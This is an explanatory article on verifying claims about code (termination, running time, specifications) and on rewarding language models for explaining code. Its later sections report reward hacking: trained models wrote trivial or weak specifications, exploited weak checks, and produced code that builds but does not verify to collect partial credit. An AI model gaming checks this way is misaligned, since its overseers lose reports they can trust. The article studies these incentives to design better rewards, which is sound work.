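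According to Li and colleagues, every deterministic program that terminates has a ranking function. One is simply the number of passes still to come, but writing it down requires knowing when the loop will end. Tools therefore search limited classes of functions, and if they find nothing, they answer "unknown". Here is a short loop that no template is likely to handle:

```python
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
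```

Whether this loop ends for every positive `n` is the Collatz problem, which defeated mathematicians for decades.

Some tools prove that a loop can run forever by finding a "lasso", a finite path to the loop followed by a cycle that can repeat forever. PROTON, the winner of recent competitions, uses bounded model checking to look for a state that recurs. Athena, another tool for C, uses a solver to search for ranking functions and recurrent sets together.

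Fathi and colleagues show how easily the details of a language can mislead these tools. One of their examples contains a loop like this:

```c
unsigned int div1 = 1;
while (div1 >= 0) div1--;
```

The loop never ends, although it looks as if it stops when `div1` drops below 0. `div1` is an unsigned number, which in C can't be negative, and subtracting 1 from 0 gives the largest number that fits. The full example has three nested loops, two of which are endless for this reason. Athena and 2LS proved that the program can run forever, three other tools reached no result, and PROTON wrongly reported that it terminates. After an automatic step split the program into one small program per loop, those three tools each found at least one endless loop, and PROTON returned "unknown".

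A second example program goes through a list of ten slots but skips the line `i++` when a slot contains 2, so it gets stuck there. The slots' values are inputs, and two of the six tools proved that some values make the program run forever. Replacing the inputs with specific values let Athena and 2LS determine whether several of the resulting programs finish, although neither had done so for the original. Results for specific values can disprove the claim that the program always finishes, but they can't prove it.

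### Letting a model propose the ranking function

Since a proposed ranking function is easier to check than to find, a language model can do the proposing. RAINFALL, the tool by Li and colleagues, marks four places in a C program where the model may add variables and assertions. It then makes three checks, which the paper illustrates with faulty answers for the loop with `x` and `y`:

1. The original code must be unchanged. One answer replaces `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which makes `x` a valid ranking function, but for a different program.
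2. The assertions must cover every condition. Another answer leaves out the condition that `x` falls in the second phase, so an endless loop could pass.
3. A verifier must prove the assertions. A third answer proposes `(-y, x - 2)`. If `x` and `y` are both 1, both components are already −1, although the loop still has a pass to go.

If a check fails, the model gets the reason or the counterexample and tries again. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs (93%). PROTON proved it for 87%, and UAutomizer and AProVE, two established tools that don't use language models, for 79% each. RAINFALL and PROTON together solved 346.

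All 358 programs terminate, so the experiment doesn't measure how well any tool recognizes endless loops. RAINFALL outputs only "terminates" or "unknown", so it never reports an endless loop. It currently handles only programs with a single `while` loop.

### Models against termination tools

The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares such tools every year. The 2025 edition had 62 tools and 33,353 tasks with C programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2025, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*). In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the competition's 2,328 termination tasks, of which about two thirds terminate on every input. The models couldn't run the programs or use other tools.

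The competition punishes wrong answers much more than it rewards right ones:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| correct "terminates" | +2 |
| correct "can run forever", with a valid witness | +1 |
| correct "can run forever", without a valid witness | 0 |
| "unknown" | 0 |
| wrong "can run forever" | −16 |
| wrong "terminates" | −32 |

A witness is a description of an infinite run that another program can check. A correct answer of "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so a tool that is right with probability $p$ gains points on average only if $2p > 32(1-p)$, which means $p$ must be above 94%. If $p$ is lower, the tool scores better on average by answering "unknown".

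Sultan and colleagues got 20 answers from each model for every program. In one version of the test, they scored a single random answer. In the other, they drew ten answers, ignored any "unknown" among them, and accepted the verdict only if all the others agreed. Any disagreement counted as "unknown". These are the average scores:

| Model | Single answer | Vote over ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
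| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

PROTON scored 3,685 in the competition, UAutomizer 3,334 and AProVE 2,219, out of a possible 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third. Voting made GPT-5 answer "unknown" for 3% of the programs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B, which gained far more from voting.

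Small differences in these scores mean little, because the four categories of programs have equal weight even though one has 34 programs and another has 1,820. One wrong "terminates" answer in the small category lowers the final score by about 550 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON.

The models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating were about three times as long, on average, as those it correctly called terminating. It made almost no mistakes on programs that test ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on 15% of a group of multi-threaded programs. The computing resources used by the models and the tools were also less comparable than the table suggests. The tools ran on ordinary processors with a 15-minute limit, while the vote took ten model calls per program.

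### Why a witness is cheap to check

GPT-5 was usually right that a program can run forever, but UAutomizer accepted its witness for only 41.4% of these correct answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 40.7%. Most of the rejected witnesses were in the right format but didn't describe a possible infinite run.

A witness that `chunk` can run forever could be the call `chunk([1], 0)` together with the statement that `i` is 0 at the start of every pass through the loop. A checker has to confirm that the call reaches the loop with `i` at 0, that the loop condition is then true, and that one pass leaves `i` at 0. These three short checks prove that the loop never ends. Producing the witness requires choosing a suitable input from infinitely many and finding a statement that stays true on every pass.

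The competition's time limits reflect this difference. Tools get 15 minutes of processor time to solve a task, but only 1.5 minutes to check a witness for an endless run (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Sultan and colleagues write that the standard checkers can check one in under a second. However, a witness may leave out some input values, which the checker then has to find. Sultan and colleagues used one checker, while the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it, so the models might have scored somewhat higher under the competition's rules.

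An answer of "terminates" earns two points without a confirmed witness, so the models' scores include answers with no proof behind them. The same is partly true of PROTON, which tests its candidate ranking functions with random inputs and bounded model checking. Someone checking an explanation should count "terminates" as confirmed only if a verifier has proved a ranking function.

The 2026 competition used a different set of 2,146 termination tasks. According to SV-COMP (2026), PROTON won again with 3,368 of 3,734 possible points, followed by UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. PROTON reached about 90% of the maximum in both years, while UAutomizer dropped from 82% to 70%. PROTON's successful runs took about 80,000 seconds of processor time in total, an average of at least 37 seconds per solved task. No language model competed on its own in either year, and the models that Sultan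 and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Sultan and colleagues also tried a more readable form of evidence, a condition describing which inputs make a program run forever. For `chunk`, this would be "`size` is at most 0 and `items` is not empty". The condition "`size` is 0 and `items` is not empty" would be sound, because every such input leads to an endless run, but incomplete, because it leaves out negative sizes. The SMT solver Z3 compared each model's condition with one written by a person and accepted it only if the two were equivalent. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact condition 87% of the time, while 80% of its witnesses in the competition's format were valid. On 40 programs with products and squares, it gave the exact condition 77% of the time. Its wrong conditions most often left out a check that comes before the loop or covered only some of the endless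 runs.

Such conditions work well in explanations, since "it finishes unless `size` is 0 or negative" is more useful than "it may not finish". But the comparison with Z3 requires a condition already known to be correct. For new code, somebody would still have to prove that the program runs forever on every input that meets the condition and finishes on all others.

### Claims about running time

An explanation may also describe how long a function takes, for example "this is O(n log n)". That means there are a constant $c$ and a size $n_0$ such that

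$$\text{steps}(x) \le c \cdot n \log n \quad\text{for every input } x \text{ of size } n \ge n_0.$$

A big-O claim about running time says that there are constants $c$ and $n_0$ such that the program takes at most $c \cdot f(n)$ steps on every input of size $n \ge n_0$. This reverses the order in a termination claim, which says that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program stops. A finite set of measurements can't confirm a big-O claim, because a larger input may be slow, or refute it, because a larger $c$ or $n_0$ may still make it true. If the constants are given, as in "at most 50 steps per item for every list", it becomes a safety claim, and one run that exceeds the bound refutes it.

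No algorithm can decide such claims for all programs. The following function again simulates a program `a` on an input `x`, this time for `n` steps:

```python
def t(n):
    if finishes_within(a, x, n):
        for i in range(n):
            for j in range(n):
                pass
```

Suppose simulating `n` steps takes time proportional to `n`. If `a` never finishes on `x`, `t` takes linear time. If `a` finishes after some number of steps, `t` takes quadratic time for every larger `n`. So "`t` is O(n log n)" is true exactly when `a` never finishes on `x`, and an algorithm that decided claims of this form would solve the halting problem.

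A practical test is to time the function while doubling the size of the input. If the time is proportional to $n^k$, each doubling multiplies it by $2^k$, so linear functions take twice as long and quadratic ones four times as long. For $n \log n$, the factor is

$$\frac{2n \log_2 (2n)}{n \log_2 n} = 2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\log_2 n}\right),$$

which is about 2.1 for a million items. Telling this apart from a factor of 2 requires measurements that are accurate to within a few percent, and other programs on the same computer can easily cause larger errors.

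Small inputs can also hide the term that dominates for large ones. A function that takes $n + n^2/1{,}000{,}000$ steps looks linear up to 10,000 items, where doubling the input multiplies the steps by 2.02, but at 100 million items the factor is almost 4. The `take_chunks` function has this problem because it removes items from the front of the caller's list. Each `items.pop(0)` makes Python move all the remaining items by one place, so emptying a list of $n$ items takes $n(n-1)/2$ moves. Python moves them as a block of memory, which is fast enough that the delay is hard to notice for short lists, but a million items need about 500 billion moves.

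When timing a program, the choice of inputs matters as much as their size. Quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it around one chosen item, takes about $n \log n$ steps on randomly ordered lists. If it always chooses the first item, it takes about $n^2/2$ steps on an already sorted list. Timing it only on random lists could therefore lead to the false conclusion that its worst case also takes about $n \log n$ steps.

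Static cost analysis derives a bound from the code instead of from sample runs, often using a ranking function. For `chunk` with a `size` of at least 1, `len(items) - i` starts at $n$ and falls by at least 1 per pass, so there are at most $n$ passes. The slices copy each item exactly once. If a pass takes at most $a$ steps apart from the copying, and copying an item takes $b$ steps, the total is at most $(a + b)\,n$ plus a constant for starting and returning, which proves that the function is linear for every list.

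A bound can also be much too high. Suppose an inner loop moves a counter `j` forward through the list and never resets it. The inner loop then makes at most $n$ passes in total, but an analysis that multiplies the bounds of the two loops gives $n^2$. This upper bound does not settle whether the function takes linear time. Refuting that claim would require a lower bound, which is a proof that the running time outgrows every multiple of $n$ on some family of ever larger inputs.

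The analysis also needs the running time of each operation. If it counts `items.pop(0)` as a single step, it will wrongly classify `take_chunks` as linear. Counting executed lines gives the same wrong result, because `pop(0)` moves the remaining items inside Python's built-in code, which the count leaves out.

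## Checking an explanation that mixes several kinds of claim

One sentence about `chunk` can combine a claim that a single run settles with a claim that needs a proof. Here is an explanation with eight claims, two of them false:

> `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4], 2)` returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`. Given a list of integers, the function returns a list of lists of integers. Given at most four items and a `size` from 1 to 4, it returns at most four pieces. Every piece has exactly `size` items, and joining the pieces in order gives back the original list. The function leaves that list unchanged, raises a `ValueError` if `size` is 0, and finishes whenever `size` is at least 1.

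By convention, each claim covers all lists of integers and every `size` of at least 1, unless the text gives other limits.

### The order of the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, but a cheap check that rarely settles anything can be a waste of time. Suppose check A costs $c_A$ and settles a claim with probability $p_A$, check B costs $c_B$ and settles it with probability $p_B$, and the two are independent. Starting with A costs $c_A + (1-p_A)\,c_B$ on average, and starting with B costs $c_B + (1-p_B)\,c_A$. Starting with A is cheaper exactly when

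$$\frac{c_A}{p_A} < \frac{c_B}{p_B}.$$

If one second of random testing per claim settles 5% of claims, testing takes an average of 20 seconds for each claim settled. A ten-minute proof attempt that settles half of them takes an average of 1,200 seconds for each, so the tests should come first.

For the explanation above, this gives the following order:

1. Make the call in the first sentence. The result matches.
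2. Make the 20 calls that cover every length from 0 to 4 and every `size` from 1 to 4, using distinct items. None returns more than four pieces. Keep the results and test the other claims on them too. `chunk([0], 2)` returned `[[0]]`, so it isn't true that every piece has exactly `size` items.
3. Call `chunk([], 0)`. It returns `[]` instead of raising a `ValueError`.
4. Test the remaining claims on 3,000 random calls. None fails.
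5. Run a type checker, then a purity analysis.
6. Translate the function into Dafny, which finds the ranking function by itself.

| Claim | Deciding check | Cost | Verdict | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| result of the stated call | the call itself | one run | confirmed | nothing |
| at most four pieces | all calls within the bound | 20 runs | confirmed | nothing |
| exactly `size` items per piece | the same 20 calls | nothing extra | refuted | nothing |
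| `ValueError` if `size` is 0 | a call with an empty list | one run | refuted | whether the author meant only non-empty lists |
| list of lists of integers | type checker | about a second | confirmed | whether the declared library types are right |
| list unchanged | purity analysis | seconds | confirmed | subclasses of `list` with their own methods |
| finishes | ranking function | seconds, plus a translation | confirmed | whether the Dafny version behaves like the Python code |
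| joining gives back the list | 3,000 random calls | under a second | undecided | almost all inputs |

A proof of the last claim needs a loop invariant and some hints for the solver. Suppose nobody wants to pay for that. The checks have then settled only a narrower claim, and the report has to make this clear:

> The claim is undecided. It has been confirmed for lists of at most four items and sizes from 1 to 4. A test of 3,000 random calls, with lists of up to 50 integers and sizes from 1 to 60, found no counterexample, so a failure rate above 0.1% on such inputs is unlikely.

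### Scoring undecided claims

Someone who trains a model to explain code has to turn these verdicts into a number. Rewards from execution traces avoid the problem of undecided claims, because a trace settles every question about its run, but most of the explanation above isn't about a single run. It has five confirmed claims, two refuted and one undecided. If the score is the share of confirmed claims, there are three obvious ways to treat the undecided one:

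| Undecided claims count as | Score | Score without the joining claim | Score with an extra false claim that no check can refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| true | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| left out | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The following is reasoning from this arithmetic, without an experiment on explanations of code behind it.

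If undecided claims count as false, a model can raise its score by deleting the joining claim, which is probably the most useful sentence in the explanation. It would learn to give examples instead of general statements. If undecided claims count as true, the model can raise its score by adding false claims that the checks can't decide, such as "for lists of more than a trillion items, the pieces come in reverse order".

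Leaving undecided claims out of the score avoids both incentives but creates another. When testing is the only practical way to check a general claim, it can refute the claim but can't confirm it. Stating the claim can then only lower the score, so a model with any doubt about it has an incentive to omit it from the explanation. An explanation with one confirmed claim and twenty undecided ones would also get a perfect score.

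A compromise is to give a small credit $e$ to a claim that survives testing and subtract a larger penalty $b$ for a refuted one, much as SV-COMP penalizes wrong verdicts. Suppose the model thinks a claim is true with probability $p$, and the tests catch a false claim of this kind with probability $s$. Stating the claim then gains, on average,

$$e - (1-p)\,s\,(e+b).$$

With $e = 0.5$, $b = 3$ and $s = 0.9$, this is positive only if $p$ is above 84%, so the model should state the claim only when it is fairly sure. But if the tests can't catch such an error at all, $s$ is 0 and the model gains $e$ however unsure it is. So the credit should shrink as $s$ falls, and one can estimate $s$ by planting errors in the code. Translation errors complicate all of these schemes, especially when false claims are rare, because many refutations will then be wrong.

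Researchers who check factual text have had to choose between the same conventions. VERISCORE, a tool that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence, gives a true claim the same label as a false one if it finds no evidence for it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VERISCORE was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Counting undecided claims as false would therefore mislabel many true ones.

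Scoring also needs a rule for answers that contain no claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, one method's precision on one dataset was 0.101 when such answers counted as 0 and 0.781 when they were left out. This implies that about 87% of the answers contained no claims.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if a comparison with retrieved documents finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so it rewards unsupported claims as if they were true. An answer of "I do not know" also gets 1, by design. The training objective penalizes moving far from the original model, which should limit how often the model avoids answering.

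### Weak but true claims

"It returns a list" is true of `chunk` and easy to confirm, but it is also true of thousands of functions that have nothing to do with splitting lists. An explanation containing only this sentence scores 1 under all three conventions, while the eight-claim explanation scores at most 0.75. Rewarding the number of confirmed claims instead would encourage the model to add trivial ones, such as that the list has a length and that its length isn't negative.

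*Core* (2024) describes two such tricks for factual text: stating vague, trivially true facts, and repeating or paraphrasing the fact most likely to be true. It addresses both by counting only claims that are informative and different from each other.

Training can produce this behavior unintentionally. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers. Some of their facts were less relevant to the question. With an added reward for relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the win rate rose to 54.4%.

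### Rewarding stronger specifications

Formal specifications have the same weakness, and there one can measure it with a verifier. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants for Dafny programs given without them. At first, training rewarded output that compiled and that Dafny could verify. The models learned to leave out anything difficult to prove and to write postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"`.

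Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for being at least as strong as a reference specification. Dafny has to prove two implications:

$$\mathit{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \mathit{pre}_{\text{new}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathit{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\mathit{post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \mathit{post}_{\text{ref}}).$$

The "subset" test checks that the new specification covers at least the inputs that the reference covers, and that its postcondition guarantees at least as much on those inputs. It has this name because, on those inputs, the new specification allows a subset of the results that the reference allows.

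Suppose the reference for `chunk` requires a `size` of at least 1 and guarantees that joining the pieces gives back `items`. A specification that requires a `size` of at least 5 fails the first test. One that guarantees only that `out` is a list fails the second, because an empty list would satisfy it even when `items` is not empty. A specification that guarantees both the joining property and the right piece sizes passes.

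The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. These are the results on 512 programs kept out of training, with one attempt per program:

| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5B, reward for verification | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5B, subset reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14B, examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
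| 14B, reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B, subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the 14B model's share of verified specifications by almost 30 percentage points, but its share of strong ones by only about three. The subset reward produced fewer verified specifications than this, but many more strong ones. On 300 harder programs made by combining several functions, the share verified rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 14.0% for the best 14B model, and the share at least as strong rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

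Claude wrote the reference specifications, and the trained models sometimes improved on them. For example, one program looks for a princess in a grid. The reference covered only grids that contain one, while the model's specification also covered grids without one, for which the program returns the position (−1, −1). The subset test accepts such an improvement but doesn't reward it any more than a specification that matches the reference.

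### Partial credit with a Dafny verifier

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis, studies the reverse task, in which the specification is fixed and the model writes the code. A program scored 1 if it built and verified, and 0.1 if it built but didn't verify. Everything else, including attempts to change the specification, scored 0.

Partial credit helps because the training method compares several answers to the same task and learns nothing if they all get the same reward. If each of $K$ answers succeeds with probability $p$, their rewards differ with probability

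$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With eight answers per task and a 2% success rate, at least one answer succeeds on only 15% of tasks. Giving credit for code that builds gives the model something to learn from on the other tasks.

In the first run, the average reward on 265 validation tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 at step 430, when the training reward was 0.595. By step 500 the training reward had risen to 0.752, but the validation reward had fallen to 0.539. The thesis interprets this gap as a sign of overfitting.

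Even the validation reward overstated the progress. The thesis examined outputs for five validation tasks and found that the model exploited weak specifications. One task required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. The model also drifted toward templates that built but did not verify, which earned the 0.1 reward.

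Such a template always builds, so it earns 0.1. A serious attempt that verifies with probability $p$ and otherwise fails to build earns $p$ on average, so the template is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 10%. Credit for an undecided claim in an explanation could create the same incentive.

Removing tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. This last figure is an average of the staged reward, although the thesis's abstract reports it as a verified pass rate of 9.7%. A model would get almost the same score if nearly all its programs built and none verified.

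A later system, which received Dafny's error messages after each failed attempt, verified 31.1% of the held-out tasks within four attempts. It also used a model with 30 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, so the error messages may have contributed little to this result. Of 320 logged validation episodes, only three succeeded after a failed first attempt.

A model that explains code has even more freedom to exploit such a reward, because it chooses its own claims and so doesn't have to find a task with a weak specification.

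### Measuring strength without a reference

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a specification's strength by running the code. They record its output on several inputs, change each output to a wrong one, and count how many of these wrong outputs the specification rejects. For a function that searches a list for a name, the reference specification rejected two of eight wrong outputs. A specification that also covered a match in the first position rejected five and already earned the full subset reward. The complete specification rejected all eight, but its reward rose only under the new measure.

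The same idea could work for explanations. `chunk([1, 2, 3], 2)` returns `[[1, 2], [3]]`. Here are four wrong results and the claims that rule them out:

| Wrong result | It returns a list of lists of integers | Joining gives back the list | Each piece has `size` items, except that the last may have fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[[1, 2]]` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| `[[2, 1], [3]]` | accepts | rejects | accepts |
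| `[[1, 2, 3]]` | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| `[[1], [2], [3]]` | accepts | accepts | rejects |

If a claim gets credit only for rejecting wrong results that no earlier claim rejected, the type claim gets none, and neither does a paraphrase of the joining claim. A claim must also be true to get credit. When Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5B model without the reward for verification, its specifications rejected 29.4% of the impossible results, compared with 22.2% with the reward, but fewer of the specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

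The full reward raised a 7B model's rejection rate on 232 long programs from 18.2% to 24.3%, while a subset reward like that of Yan and colleagues lowered it to 17.6%. Building all the tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250 in model calls, or about five cents per program.

A finite set of wrong results can miss a gap in the specification, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Changing outputs tests only claims about return values, so checking claims about side effects or termination would require faulty versions of the program. And an explanation that restates the code line by line could rule out every wrong result without helping anyone understand the function. That last point is an inference, since the experiments involved only formal specifications.

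### Requiring coverage

A score could also require an explanation to cover certain topics, such as results, exceptions, side effects and termination, so that "It returns a list" would no longer be enough. None of the experiments described here tested this requirement, but attempts to reward detail in factual text suggest some problems.

One difficulty is deciding how much an answer should contain. A common score sets the target at the median number of claims made by a group of models. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, changing the group can shift the score of identical answers by more than 0.1. Another difficulty is padding. When *Learning to Reason for Factuality* gave more weight to detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original model, but its win rate was only 45.7%, even with the reward for relevance.

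Basing the list of topics on the code, for example by requiring one claim for each branch, would be less arbitrary. But `chunk` has no separate branch for a `size` of 0, so an explanation could follow this rule without mentioning the endless loop. A fixed list of topics would include termination, but it would also push the model toward low-confidence claims.

### Checking only a sample

Proofs are too slow to run on every claim during training. The first run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* made about 200,000 verifier calls. If each had been a 30-minute proof search, they would have taken 100,000 hours. Trying to prove a random 5% of the claims that pass the quick tests would reduce that to at most 5,000 hours.

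To keep the average penalty the same, the score has to punish each detected error more. If the penalty for a false claim should be $L$ and a fraction $q$ of claims gets the expensive check, each error found there costs $L/q$. Assuming that the check catches every false claim, the average penalty is still $L$, but its standard deviation is

$$L\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},$$

or about $4.4L$ for $q = 0.05$. This is a calculation, and no experiment here tests sampled proofs as a reward. The noise is a serious objection for training methods that compare a few answers to the same question, because two equally wrong answers can get very different scores.
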